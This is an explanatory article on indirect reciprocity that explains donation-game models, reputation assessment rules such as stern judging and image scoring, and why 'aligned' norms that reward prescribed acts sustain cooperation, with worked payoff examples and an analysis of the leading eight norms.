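# Aligned norms in indirect reciprocity: why norms that reward what they prescribe can sustain cooperation

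## What are indirect reciprocity and a social norm?

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help strangers and are later helped by third parties. These third parties have seen or heard of the help, which gave the helper a reputation as a person worth helping. Under direct reciprocity, the person who received the help returns it, so the two have to meet again. The biologist Richard Alexander drew this distinction in the 1970s. *The basis of morality* (Sigmund, 2013) reduces his mechanism to a chain in which A helps B, C sees this and later helps A, and D sees that and later helps C. No two people in the chain need to meet twice, so the mechanism can work in groups too large for direct reciprocity.

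The chain depends on C judging whether A deserves help. This is hard if A refused to help somebody who never helps anyone, or if A did help such a person. A social norm specifies both how people should act and how observers should judge those actions, and these two parts can conflict. Odouard and Price (2022), in *Tit for Tattling*, call a norm aligned if it rewards the acts it prescribes, so that anyone who follows it earns a good reputation. To study whether alignment matters for cooperation, researchers usually use a very small game.

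### The donation game

Two strangers meet, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can cooperate, which gives the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor, or defect, which means doing nothing. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) uses b = 3 and c = 1 to plot which ways of behaving spread through a population. With these values, cooperation costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 3, and defection leaves both with 0.

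If the encounter stands alone, the donor is choosing between −1 and 0, and the recipient has no move that could change the comparison. So defection pays. It's easier to see what the group loses by this if each of the two strangers decides whether to help the other. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, give the four payoffs as b − c, −c, b and 0, which here come to:

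| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other person does, you gain exactly 1 by defecting. Two people who both reason this way end up with 0 each when they could have had 2 each. (This makes the donation game a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest.)

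Reputation gives people a reason to help, because refusing now can lose them help later. In the simplest model that Sigmund describes, donors refuse anyone they know to have refused help before. They know a recipient's record with probability q, and they help when they don't know it. Consider a person who acts once as donor and once as recipient in a population where everyone else has a clean record. If she helps, she gives up 1 and receives 3, for a total of 2. If she never helps, she receives the 3 only from donors who don't know her record, which averages 3(1 − q). Helping is better when 2 is more than 3(1 − q), which means q is above one third. In general, a selfish person has reason to help strangers when q is above c/b.

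### Action rules and assessment rules

That model already contains a rather crude social norm, which is to refuse those who have refused and to think badly of anyone who refuses. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, build a norm from two separate parts. An action rule determines what the donor does, and an assessment rule determines the reputation the donor earns by doing it. A reputation is either good or bad.

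Three action rules turn up in nearly every paper:

| Action rule | Towards a good recipient | Towards a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator (ALLC) | cooperate | cooperate |
| Unconditional defector (ALLD) | defect | defect |
| Discriminator (DISC) | cooperate | defect |

Only discriminators consider reputation, so a good one brings its owner nothing in a population made up entirely of unconditional types. Discriminators make a good reputation worth b points (3 in this example).

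An action rule can also depend on the donor's own reputation. This gives four situations (donor good or bad, recipient good or bad) with two possible acts in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 action rules. Under one of these, the contrite discriminator, a donor acts like an ordinary discriminator when their own reputation is good but cooperates with everyone when it is bad.

The order of an assessment rule describes how much information it uses. A first-order rule depends only on what the donor did. A second-order rule also depends on the recipient's reputation, so an observer can judge a refusal to help a bad person differently from a refusal to help a good one. Refusing to help a bad recipient is called justified defection, whether or not the rule excuses it. A third-order rule also depends on the donor's previous reputation. For example, helping a bad recipient might count as good if the donor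 was in bad standing but as bad if the donor was in good standing. There are 4 possible first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules. Peña and colleagues also let the judgement depend on the other player's act, which makes sense in games where both players choose, and this gives 65,536 possible rules.

Four rules have had most of the attention. The first, image scoring, is the first-order rule with which the mathematical study of reputation began in 1998. The other three are second-order rules. Each column below is one complete assessment rule:

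| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

The four rules agree about conduct towards good recipients, shown in the top two rows of the table, and differ only over conduct towards bad ones (*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, 2026). A donor can help or refuse a bad recipient, and an observer can judge each act good or bad, so these are the only four rules possible once the top half is fixed. Under image scoring, the bottom half repeats the top half, so helping is good and refusing is bad whoever the recipient is. Simple standing counts both acts towards a bad recipient as good, and shunning counts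 both as bad. Stern judging reverses the verdicts of the top half, so that helping a bad recipient is bad and refusing is good.

To see the two parts of a norm working together, suppose everybody is a discriminator, and Ana meets Ben, who is bad. Ana refuses to help him. Under simple standing or stern judging, this makes Ana good, so when Cleo later meets her, Cleo helps. Under image scoring or shunning, the same refusal makes Ana bad, so Cleo refuses. When Cleo is judged under stern judging, her help counts as good only because Ana was good at the time. Each new verdict replaces the old one, so under a first- or second-order rule, of a person's own actions, only the last one as a donor affects their reputation. Other people's earlier conduct can still affect it through the recipient's reputation.

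The vocabulary in this literature is not settled. For Glynatsi and colleagues, a "social norm" is the action rule and the assessment rule together, as it is above. Peña and colleagues use "social norm" for the assessment rule alone and call the pair a "moral system". Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, and Kawakatsu and colleagues also mean just the assessment rule. So if one paper reports that "stern judging" sustains cooperation and another reports the same of "the stern judging norm", it's worth checking which action rule each uses (usually the discriminator). The meaning of "standing" varies too. Odouard and Price use it for the rule in the simple standing column, but elsewhere it names a third-order rule.

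### Errors, and who holds the opinion

Without errors, these distinctions might never show. If everyone in a population of discriminators starts out good, everyone helps everyone, so nobody faces a bad recipient and the bottom half of the table goes unused. Modellers therefore add errors, usually at a low rate such as 2%, partly for realism and partly because errors produce the bad reputations on which the rules disagree.

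An error of action, also called an execution or implementation error, happens when a donor means to cooperate but fails to, perhaps for lack of money or time. Most models assume that a donor who means to defect never fails, since defecting only requires doing nothing. An error of assessment happens when the observer assigns the opposite of the reputation that the rule calls for. Glynatsi and colleagues also consider errors of perception, in which the observer mistakes a defection for cooperation. Errors of perception and assessment differ slightly. Under simple standing, a donor who meets a bad recipient earns a good reputation by either cooperating or defecting, so an observer who misperceives the action still assigns the right reputation. An assessment error makes the reputation wrong whatever the donor did.

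As long as assessment errors occur at some positive rate, the share of good people settles at a level that doesn't depend on who was good at the start. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, the norm is stern judging, and only assessment errors happen. Every donor's action then counts as good, but each verdict is wrong with probability 0.02, so in the long run 98% of people are good. The models compare payoffs in this settled state.

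Under public assessment, everyone shares the same opinion of whether a person is good. In the standard account, a single observer watches the encounter, applies the assessment rule and tells everybody the result. If the observer makes a mistake, the whole community holds the same mistaken view until the person next acts as a donor and someone judges them again. Radzvilavicius and colleagues regard the assumption of public assessment as reasonable where a central institution issues the judgements or where gossip quickly brings opinions into agreement, but add that such conditions are rare in human populations.

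Under private assessment, each observer keeps their own opinion of everyone else. Sigmund (2012), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, represents these opinions as a table of images with a row for each observer and a column for each person observed, so Ben can be good in Ana's row and bad in Cleo's. If Ana and Cleo both follow a stern norm that condemns helping bad people, Ana can help Ben because she thinks he is good, and Cleo will judge her bad for it. Kawakatsu and colleagues also study an intermediate case, group-wise assessment, in which members of a group agree with one another but may disagree with other groups.

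### What it takes for a norm to be stable

A norm that produces plenty of cooperation once everyone follows it may still not last, because someone may find a more profitable way to behave and others may copy it. Evolutionary models test for this by adding a vanishingly small number of mutants, who follow a different action rule, to a population of residents, who follow the norm. The difference needn't be genetic, since a mutant may be a person trying something new, and success may spread by imitation. Mutants are so rare that they meet only residents and don't affect the residents' reputations. If they earn more than the residents, they multiply and are said to invade. A norm is evolutionarily stable if every rare mutant strategy earns less than the residents do.

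The numbers from the donation game are enough to work out a few cases. Each payoff below is a player's total from one turn as donor and one as recipient, assuming public assessment and no errors.

- If the residents are unconditional cooperators, they earn 2. A lone defector earns 3 and invades, and no assessment rule can prevent it, since the residents ignore reputations.
- If the residents are unconditional defectors, they earn 0. A lone cooperator pays 1, gets nothing back and earns −1.
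- If the residents are discriminators who all start out good, they earn 2. A lone defector refuses good recipients, which is bad in every column of the table, and from then on earns 0.

Universal defection is therefore evolutionarily stable under every assessment rule, as Glynatsi and colleagues confirm in their general analysis. Because a stable norm can still leave everyone defecting, researchers look for norms that are both stable and cooperative.

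The discriminators don't yet meet the definition above, under which a tie is a failure. If everyone is good and there are no errors, a lone unconditional cooperator among them behaves as they do and earns the same 2. The classic definition, from the biologist John Maynard Smith, allows a tie if the residents do better than the mutants in encounters with mutants. Odouard and Price require a strict advantage because it also protects the residents against combinations of invaders, where a third strategy might support a mutant that couldn't have prospered alone. In practice, errors break the tie. They create some bad recipients, whom the unconditional cooperator helps and the discriminator refuses, and which of the two earns more then depends on the assessment rule.

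In most of these models, a mutant can change how it acts but not how the community judges. It can start helping everybody, for example, but it can't decide that stern judging is too harsh and start assigning reputations by another rule. Glynatsi and colleagues justify this restriction by public assessment, since a single dissenter can't change reputations that come from a process the whole population shares. Sigmund warns that a norm's stability in this sense means no other action rule can invade, and doesn't imply that no other assessment rule can. If a population uses two assessment rules, its members can no longer share a single reputation for each person, because a donor who has just helped a bad recipient is good under simple standing and bad under stern judging. Odouard and Price drop the restriction. After each encounter, their agents tag the partner they just met with a 0 or 1, chosen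 however they like, so a mutant can change how it judges as well as how it acts.

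## When does a norm reward the behaviour it prescribes?

An aligned norm rewards the acts it prescribes. Odouard and Price, who introduced the term, explain that if a norm prescribes defection against people in bad standing, it must also reward people for defecting against them. Image scoring is not aligned when discriminators use it, because it gives Ana a bad reputation for refusing to help Ben, whose own reputation is bad. Yet Ben's bad reputation harms him only because people like Ana refuse to help him.

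A norm rewards an act in two steps. Under the assessment rule, the act earns a good reputation, and under the action rule, that reputation earns help from the next donor. Alignment is therefore a property of the two rules together, so an assessment rule such as stern judging can't be classified as aligned or not without specifying the action rule.

When Odouard and Price go on to recommend stern judging for discriminators, they add something that their definition leaves out. They describe the norm as rewarding everything it prescribes and also punishing whatever it doesn't prescribe. These are separate requirements, so they need separate names:

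- **Reward condition:** every act that the norm prescribes earns a good reputation.
- **Penalty condition:** every departure from what the norm prescribes earns a bad reputation.

A norm that meets the reward condition is aligned, and a norm that meets both conditions is consistent. An aligned norm can be far from consistent. For example, an assessment rule that rates everyone as good whatever they do meets the reward condition with any action rule, so the resulting norm is aligned. But a person who refuses to help anyone then has the same reputation as everyone else, so the next donor learns nothing from it.

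### The formal statement

"Consistent" is the word that Peña and colleagues use, and they state both conditions as equations. They write p for the action rule, which takes a person's own reputation r₁ and the other player's reputation r₂ and returns an act. They write d for the assessment rule, which takes both reputations and both acts and returns the person's new reputation. The symbol ¬ switches an act to its opposite. For each of the four combinations of reputations, a consistent norm satisfies

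d(r₁, r₂, p(r₁, r₂), p(r₂, r₁)) = good

d(r₁, r₂, ¬p(r₁, r₂), p(r₂, r₁)) = bad

The upper line is the reward condition and the lower line is the penalty condition. The last entry in each is the other player's action, which follows the action rule in both lines. In games where both players choose, the conditions therefore don't determine how to assess a player whose partner breaks the rule. If Ana helps Ben as she should while Ben wrongly refuses to help Ana, a consistent norm can make Ana either good or bad. An assessment rule for such a game has 16 entries and the equations fix only eight of them, so each action rule has 2⁸ = 256 consistent assessment rules.

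In the donation game only the donor acts, and the loophole disappears. A third-order rule has eight entries, one for each of the two acts in each of the four situations. The reward condition fixes the four entries for prescribed acts and leaves 2⁴ = 16 aligned rules for each action rule. The penalty condition fixes the other four entries, so exactly one third-order rule is consistent with each action rule. For the discriminator, that rule is stern judging.

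The equations concern acts rather than intentions, and they leave out errors. A failed attempt to help or a mistaken judgement can still give someone a bad reputation, so people who follow an aligned norm have good reputations only most of the time.

Consistency guarantees that people who follow the prescribed action rule are good more often than anyone who follows a different rule. Peña and colleagues prove this for the case in which nobody fails to carry out an intended act. They also prove the converse, that if a norm is not consistent, some other action rule earns a good reputation at least as often as the prescribed one. Under simple standing, for example, an unconditional cooperator never does anything that counts as bad, so she is good exactly as often as a discriminator.

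### Norms tested context by context

When the recipient is good, discriminators and contrite discriminators both help. Under all four rules in the earlier table, helping is the only good act towards a good recipient, so both conditions hold. The norms differ when the recipient is bad.

Suppose again that everyone is a discriminator and that Ana meets Ben, who is bad, so she should refuse to help him. Under image scoring, refusing makes her bad and helping would make her good. Both conditions fail, and she can stay good only by breaking the norm.

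Shunning also makes Ana bad for refusing to help Ben, so the reward condition fails. The penalty condition holds, because helping him would have made her bad as well. Unlike image scoring, shunning gives her no incentive to help him, because she would give up c and still lose her good reputation.

Under simple standing, Ana is good whether she helps or refuses, so the reward condition holds and the penalty condition fails. Under stern judging, refusing makes her good and helping would have made her bad, so both conditions hold.

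The same test works for the "leading eight", the best-known list of successful norms. In 2004 the biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa published a search of all 4,096 pairings of an action rule with a third-order assessment rule. Only eight were both highly cooperative and evolutionarily stable in the donation game. For each of the eight, Glynatsi and colleagues tabulate the prescribed act and the verdict on each possible act, which is enough to check the two conditions. The table below omits good recipients, because both conditions hold for them under every norm listed. Each cell begins with the prescribed act.

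| Norm | Action rule | Good donor, bad recipient | Bad donor, bad recipient | Reward condition | Penalty condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | discriminator | refuse: bad; help: good | refuse: bad; help: good | fails | fails |
| Shunning | discriminator | refuse: bad; help: bad | refuse: bad; help: bad | fails | holds |
| L1 (Standing) | contrite discriminator | refuse: good; help: good | help: good; refuse: bad | holds | fails |
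| L2 (Consistent Standing) | contrite discriminator | refuse: good; help: bad | help: good; refuse: bad | holds | holds |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | discriminator | refuse: good; help: good | refuse: good; help: good | holds | fails |
| L4 | discriminator | refuse: good; help: good | refuse: good; help: bad | holds | fails |
| L5 | discriminator | refuse: good; help: bad | refuse: good; help: good | holds | fails |
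| L6 (Stern Judging) | discriminator | refuse: good; help: bad | refuse: good; help: bad | holds | holds |
| L7 (Staying) | discriminator | refuse: good; help: good | refuse: bad; help: bad | fails | fails |
| L8 (Judging) | discriminator | refuse: good; help: bad | refuse: bad; help: bad | fails | holds |

L1 to L6 are aligned. L7 and L8 are misaligned in only one situation: a bad donor who meets a bad recipient and refuses to help, as prescribed, stays bad. Helping would not improve the donor's reputation either, so the donor can recover only after meeting a good recipient. L8 condemns every departure from what it prescribes, but only L2 and L6 do this and are also aligned, which makes them consistent. The list could not include more than two consistent norms, because the leading eight use only two action rules and each has only one consistent third-order rule.

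The leading eight are easier to remember if you think of each third-order rule as two second-order rules, one for judging good donors and one for judging bad donors. The rule for good donors is either simple standing or stern judging, and the rule for bad donors is any of the four familiar rules, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 combinations. L4, for example, applies simple standing to good donors and stern judging to bad ones, and L5 does the reverse.

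L1 and L2 judge bad donors by image scoring, which is misaligned with the discriminator. This causes no trouble here because a contrite discriminator with a bad reputation helps everyone, and image scoring gives a good reputation to any donor who helps. Stern judging becomes misaligned when paired with the contrite discriminator, because a bad donor who tries to make amends by helping a bad recipient earns another bad reputation.

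Glynatsi and colleagues also summarise the leading eight in four principles. Good donors who help good recipients stay good, donors who refuse good recipients become bad, good donors can refuse bad recipients and stay good, and bad donors can recover by helping good recipients. Together these principles ensure that the reward condition holds in three of the four situations. None of them covers a bad donor meeting a bad recipient, so L7 and L8 can satisfy all four and still be misaligned.

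### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that a justified refusal shouldn't harm the person who refuses is decades older than the term "aligned norm". Marietta Leina's 2024 thesis, *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, credits the concept of good standing to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden, who co-supervised the thesis. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein published a modified version of the concept in 2001.

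Sugden was writing about direct reciprocity, in which the same two players meet repeatedly. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. FAO's *Co-operation and limited rationality* explains that one mistaken defection starts an endless chain of retaliation. Much as with image scoring, a player defects because tit for tat requires it, and the opponent then punishes that defection as if it were a fresh offence.

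Sugden's alternative, which he called T1, tracks each player's standing, which is good at the start. A player loses good standing by defecting when T1 requires cooperation, and regains it by cooperating in one later round. T1 requires a player to cooperate if the opponent is in good standing or the player's own standing is bad. Otherwise the player defects.

Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and Ana defects against Ben by mistake. She earns 3 in that round and he earns −1. In the next round Ana cooperates to make amends and Ben defects, so she earns −1 and he earns 3. T1 required Ben to defect, so he keeps his standing, and both return to cooperation in the third round and earn 2 each. Over the first two rounds each earns a total of 2 instead of the 4 they would have earned without the mistake, so Ben is only partly compensated. Sugden regarded the amount of reparation as a matter of convention, and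 FAO describes variants, T2 and T3, that require two or three rounds of it.

In later models, T1's action rule is called the contrite discriminator. Its rule for losing and regaining standing matches L1, because a player in good standing who cooperates when T1 prescribes defection stays in good standing. So Sugden's norm was aligned but not consistent.

A player's standing with one partner doesn't yet help strangers, who need to know how a new partner has treated other people. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gave each person a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, which changes systematically. The paper proves a folk theorem (game theorists' name for a result showing that repeated play can sustain a wide range of outcomes). With such labels, a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome, so labels can support many different patterns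 of behaviour.

### What the conditions leave open

A misaligned norm can be almost fully cooperative. Peña and colleagues show that, when errors are rare, nearly everyone ends up with a good reputation as long as the prescribed act earns one between two good people and in at least two of the other three situations. The norm can therefore fail to reward the prescribed act in one of those three, though the harm this does depends on which one.

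When discriminators make only assessment errors, at a rate of 2%, they help exactly those who are good. The cooperation rate under stern judging therefore equals the share of good people, 98%, and L3 to L5 match it. The formulas in Peña and colleagues give an only slightly lower rate for L7 and L8, 97.96%, because only about four meetings in 10,000 involve two bad people. If a norm's one failure is instead that good donors become bad by refusing bad recipients, the rate drops to 87.5%. Good donors meet bad recipients much more often than two bad people meet, and each donor who becomes bad this way is another bad recipient for others to refuse.

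Alignment also doesn't depend on whether observers agree. Under image scoring, everyone can agree that Ana is bad for refusing to help Ben, and the norm is still misaligned. Under private assessment, Ana can follow stern judging and still lose her good reputation with Cleo, because Cleo's opinion of Ben differs from hers. Peña and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming public assessment.

Even when reputations are public, a person may disagree with her own because she knows it is wrong. Odouard and Price discuss this case. Suppose Ana behaves well but an observer mistakenly gives her a bad reputation, and Ben then refuses to help her. Stern judging requires Ana to call Ben good for refusing. In their model she has a reason to comply, since an observer may penalise her for judging him otherwise. They concede that this may be too neat an explanation of why someone would so easily accept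 a mistaken verdict on herself.

Peña and colleagues liken consistency to an absence of hypocrisy, because people judge others by the standard they act on themselves. This reasonably describes a community in which everyone follows the norm, but it doesn't apply to individuals. Someone who refuses to help good recipients and condemns others for doing the same is a hypocrite, even if the community's norm is stern judging. Discriminators who judge by image scoring condemn one another for refusals that any of them would have made, although none has broken the norm.

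Alignment also doesn't make a norm good. Suppose a norm prescribes defection against everybody, and defection earns a good reputation while cooperation earns a bad one. Every prescribed act then earns a good reputation and every departure a bad one, so both equations hold in all four situations. Apart from the effects of errors, everyone has a good reputation and earns 0. The norm would also last, because universal defection is always evolutionarily stable.

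This norm violates neither equation. Peña and colleagues exclude it from their full definition only because they call a norm "consistent" only if its action rule responds to reputation. They use this restriction to focus on norms that could sustain cooperation. It also excludes unconditional cooperation judged by image scoring, which satisfies both equations but which a lone defector can invade.

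Requiring people to respond to reputation doesn't solve the problem. Odouard and Price describe a "reverse-discriminator", who helps the bad and refuses the good, the opposite of what a discriminator does. Suppose everyone acts this way, and the assessment rule judges these acts good and their opposites bad. Both conditions hold, but nearly everyone becomes good, so almost nobody receives help.

A good reputation is no reward in such a place. If you swap the words "good" and "bad" throughout, people behave exactly as before, but they are now ordinary discriminators who earn a bad reputation for every act the norm prescribes. The equations therefore capture what Odouard and Price mean by a reward only when "good" is the reputation that attracts help. Peña and colleagues address this by also requiring that good donors cooperate with good recipients and defect against bad ones.

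Without that requirement, consistency does not determine the level of cooperation. Of the 14 action rules that respond to reputation, seven require good donors to refuse good recipients, and a consistent norm built on any of these produces almost no cooperation when errors are rare. Odouard and Price accept that a population may have both cooperative and defecting stable states. They expect even weak competition between groups to favour the cooperative states, because a stable norm already sustains cooperation within each group.

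## How does rewarding prescribed behaviour stabilise cooperation?

A donor who helps loses c immediately and can benefit only later, through her reputation. So whether she should help depends on how much helping improves her chance of having a good reputation and how much that reputation is worth to her. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate both quantities under public assessment, which gives them an exact test of stability for every norm up to the third order.

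### What a good reputation is worth

Suppose Ana and Ben live in the same population and follow the same norm, but today Ana has a good reputation and Ben has a bad one. The value of a good reputation, V, is the average amount by which Ana's future earnings exceed Ben's. If the game never ends, both totals grow without limit, but the gap between them stays finite because their reputations eventually stop depending on where they started.

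In each round of the model, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Suppose everyone is a discriminator and the assessment rule is first- or second-order. If Ana and Ben are recipients in the next round, Ana receives b and Ben receives nothing. Recipients keep their reputations, so the gap V still lies ahead of them. If they are donors instead, they act alike, because a discriminator ignores her own reputation. They also have the same chance of a good verdict, because the rule ignores the donor's old reputation, so the gap closes. This gives

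V = ½(b + V) + ½ × 0

and therefore V = b. People have, on average, one turn as a recipient before their next turn as a donor, so a bad reputation costs them one missed benefit. With b = 3, a good reputation is worth 3 under image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning alike, whatever the error rate in assessment.

For third-order norms, Glynatsi and colleagues derive a formula of the form

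V = (extra benefit − extra cost) / (1 − persistence)

The extra benefit is how much more a good person gains than a bad one in a turn as a recipient. The extra cost is how much more a good person spends than a bad one in a turn as a donor. Persistence is how much being good now changes the chance of being good after that turn. If a bad reputation is hard to lose, persistence is high and a good reputation is worth more.

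### When following the norm is the best reply

Let R(help) and R(refuse) be the probabilities that each act makes the donor good, including the effect of errors. Helping is worthwhile if the improvement in her chance of being good, multiplied by V, is greater than c. A norm is evolutionarily stable exactly when its prescriptions agree with this comparison in all four combinations of reputations:

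[R(help) − R(refuse)] × V > c, where the norm prescribes helping

[R(help) − R(refuse)] × V < c, where the norm prescribes refusing

It's enough to check one departure at a time. If every single departure loses money, a mutant who departs repeatedly just collects more losses.

This also explains why unconditional defection is stable under every assessment rule. If nobody acts on reputations, V is zero, so the left-hand side is zero in every situation and refusing is always the best reply. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same for groups that contribute to a common pool.

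With b = 3, c = 1 and an assessment error rate of 5%, an act that should make the donor good does so with probability 0.95, and an act that should make her bad makes her good by mistake with probability 0.05. If the rule assigns different reputations to the two acts, choosing the one that should make her good raises her chance of being good by 0.9, which is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Subtracting the cost of 1 leaves a net gain of 1.7 from helping a good recipient under all four rules.

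The rules differ when the recipient is bad. Under image scoring, helping still improves the donor's reputation, so she gains 1.7. Under simple standing and shunning, helping and refusing earn the same verdict, so she loses 1 by helping. Under stern judging, she loses 1 by helping and also damages a reputation worth 3, for a total loss of 3.7.

| Assessment rule | Net gain from helping a good recipient | Net gain from helping a bad recipient | Best reply among discriminators |
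|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | +1.7 | +1.7 | help everyone |
| Simple standing | +1.7 | −1 | discriminate |
| Stern judging | +1.7 | −3.7 | discriminate |
| Shunning | +1.7 | −1 | discriminate |

All first-order rules have the same problem as image scoring. They ignore the recipient's reputation, so helping improves the donor's reputation by the same amount whether the recipient is good or bad. Discrimination is a strict best reply only if that improvement is worth more than c when the recipient is good and less than c when the recipient is bad, which no first-order rule can achieve. Unconditional cooperation isn't stable either, because V is zero when everyone helps regardless of reputation. Unconditional defection is therefore the only strictly stable action rule under first-order assessment.

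A first-order rule can at best ensure that donors earn the same whatever they do. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, show that, when errors are rare, this happens if observers always approve of helping and forgive a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, or two thirds in this example. Donors then have no reason either to abandon discrimination or to keep to it.

Simple standing and stern judging produce stable discrimination over exactly the same range of benefits and costs, because the condition that limits both concerns good recipients, where the two rules agree. With a 5% assessment error, the benefit b must be at least 1.11 times the cost c. If action and perception errors also each occur 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 1.23 under the formula that Glynatsi and colleagues derive.

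The rules still differ in how much a mutant loses. Glynatsi and colleagues compared residents with all 15 possible mutant action rules, setting every error rate at 10%, and found a larger average payoff gap under stern judging than under simple standing. They suggest that this larger gap, rather than stability under a wider range of conditions, may explain why stern judging has done better in many evolutionary simulations.

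### How many people stay good

A stable norm produces little cooperation if most people are bad, since discriminators refuse to help them. Let h be the share of good people once it has settled. A donor and a recipient are both good with probability h², both bad with probability (1 − h)², and otherwise one of each. In the settled state, the share of donors who come out of their encounters good must equal h:

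h = h² g(G,G) + h(1 − h)[g(G,B) + g(B,G)] + (1 − h)² g(B,B)

Here g(G,B), for example, is the probability that a good donor who does what the norm prescribes towards a bad recipient comes out good.

Under an aligned norm, every prescribed act should earn a good reputation, so with assessment errors of 5% all four values of g are 0.95, and the equation gives h = 0.95. This holds for any aligned norm, because the calculation does not depend on how the norm judges departures from the prescribed acts. Under both simple standing and stern judging, therefore, 95% of discriminators have good reputations.

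Under image scoring and shunning, a discriminator who meets a good recipient helps and comes out good with probability 0.95. If the recipient is bad, she refuses and comes out good with probability only 0.05. So

h = 0.95h + 0.05(1 − h)

which gives h = ½. The answer is one half for any assessment error rate above zero and below one half, because the error rate cancels. In effect, each donor copies the recipient's reputation, and occasional errors flip the copy in either direction. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, describe a bad image under image scoring as contagious, and the same is true under shunning.

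Bad reputations spread gradually. If everyone starts out good, about two thirds are still good after each person has been a donor ten times. But the share of good people eventually falls below one half if willing donors sometimes fail to help, because these failures only turn good people bad. If 5% of attempts to help fail, the share settles at 34% under image scoring and shunning, compared with 91% under simple standing and stern judging.

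The shares let us check the best replies against actual payoffs. As before, the payoffs below come from one turn as a donor and one as a recipient, and the only errors are in assessment. Each mutant is alone in a population of discriminators.

| Assessment rule | Good discriminators | Discriminator's payoff | Lone unconditional cooperator | Lone unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.15 |
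| Simple standing | 95% | 1.90 | 1.85 | 0.285 |
| Stern judging | 95% | 1.90 | 1.715 | 0.285 |
| Shunning | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

Under image scoring, the unconditional cooperator earns 0.85 more than the discriminators because half the recipients she meets are bad, and she gains a net 1.7 from helping each of them. She is also good 95% of the time, while the discriminators who follow the norm are good only half the time. This is an example of the weakness that Peña and colleagues proved for inconsistent norms.

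Under shunning, discrimination is stable, and both mutants in the table do much worse than the residents, but only half of all encounters end in help. Punishing departures from the norm keeps people following it, even though it gives half of them a bad reputation. Shunning doesn't meet the reward condition because observers don't approve of justified refusals. If they did, the norm would become stern judging, and the share of people with a good reputation would rise from 50% to 95%.

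Observers wouldn't need to approve every justified refusal. Murase and Hilbe study stochastic norms, under which an act earns a good reputation with some probability between zero and one. For second-order rules that otherwise work like shunning, they find that any positive chance of approval for a justified refusal is enough for full cooperation as the error rate approaches zero. At an error rate of 5%, the size of that chance matters more. If observers intend to approve one justified refusal in ten, 74% of people have good reputations, and if they intend to approve half, 91% do.

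Rewarding prescribed acts keeps people's reputations good, and discriminators help people with good reputations, so cooperation follows. Stability depends instead on the difference between the reputations earned by helping and by refusing. Where the norm prescribes refusing, the reward condition also ensures stability, because refusing already earns the best available reputation. Helping can't improve on that and would reduce the donor's payoff by c. The norm therefore doesn't need to punish people for helping those with bad reputations, which is why simple standing works without being consistent.

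Where the norm prescribes helping, the reward condition isn't enough. Refusing must also make the donor bad, because a donor who would be good anyway has no reason to bear the cost c. An assessment rule that rates everyone as good is aligned with the discriminator but fails for this reason. Under a consistent norm, a prescribed act of help always improves the donor's reputation and a prescribed refusal is always better for her than helping, so the only remaining requirement is that V be large enough to cover the cost after errors.

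### The search that found the leading eight

In *How should we define goodness?*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa found the leading eight by testing all 4,096 norms, without assuming in advance which acts deserved praise. Their tests allowed for failed attempts to help and for false reports to the public. Eight norms passed, if a norm and its copy with "good" and "bad" swapped count as one. *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* notes that the leading eight's average payoff stays close to the maximum of b − c, even if the benefit of help, b, only slightly exceeds its cost, c.

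Ohtsuki and Iwasa reported that under all eight norms, helping good people is good and refusing them is bad. They also reported that refusing bad people is good because it works as a sanction, except when the donor is bad under L7 and L8. Their follow-up, *The leading eight* (2006), described the successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Retaliation here includes justifying the punishment, so that a person who refuses to help a defector doesn't become the next target.

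Murase and Hilbe later derived the list mathematically, which shows why each part is necessary. They assume that errors are very rare and look for norms under which almost everyone is good and almost everyone helps.

A good donor must help a good recipient, and helping must keep the donor good while refusing makes her bad. Otherwise, defectors could save c by refusing and lose nothing. Good donors must also refuse bad recipients. Since nearly every donor is good, a bad person would otherwise receive as much help as anyone else, and a good reputation would bring no benefit.

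Bad reputations created by errors must also die out. On average, a bad person is a recipient once before their next turn as a donor. As a recipient, they meet a good donor, who refuses to help. As a donor, they can recover their good reputation by helping somebody good. Under image scoring and shunning, refusing to help a bad person makes the donor bad. Each bad person therefore creates one more, on average, before recovering, so bad reputations accumulate as new errors occur. Under the leading eight, good donors stay good when they refuse bad recipients, so one bad reputation doesn't lead to others.

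Finally, a bad donor who meets a good recipient must become good by helping and stay bad by refusing. These requirements fix five of the eight entries in the assessment rule. The other three are the verdicts on a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each verdict can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms.

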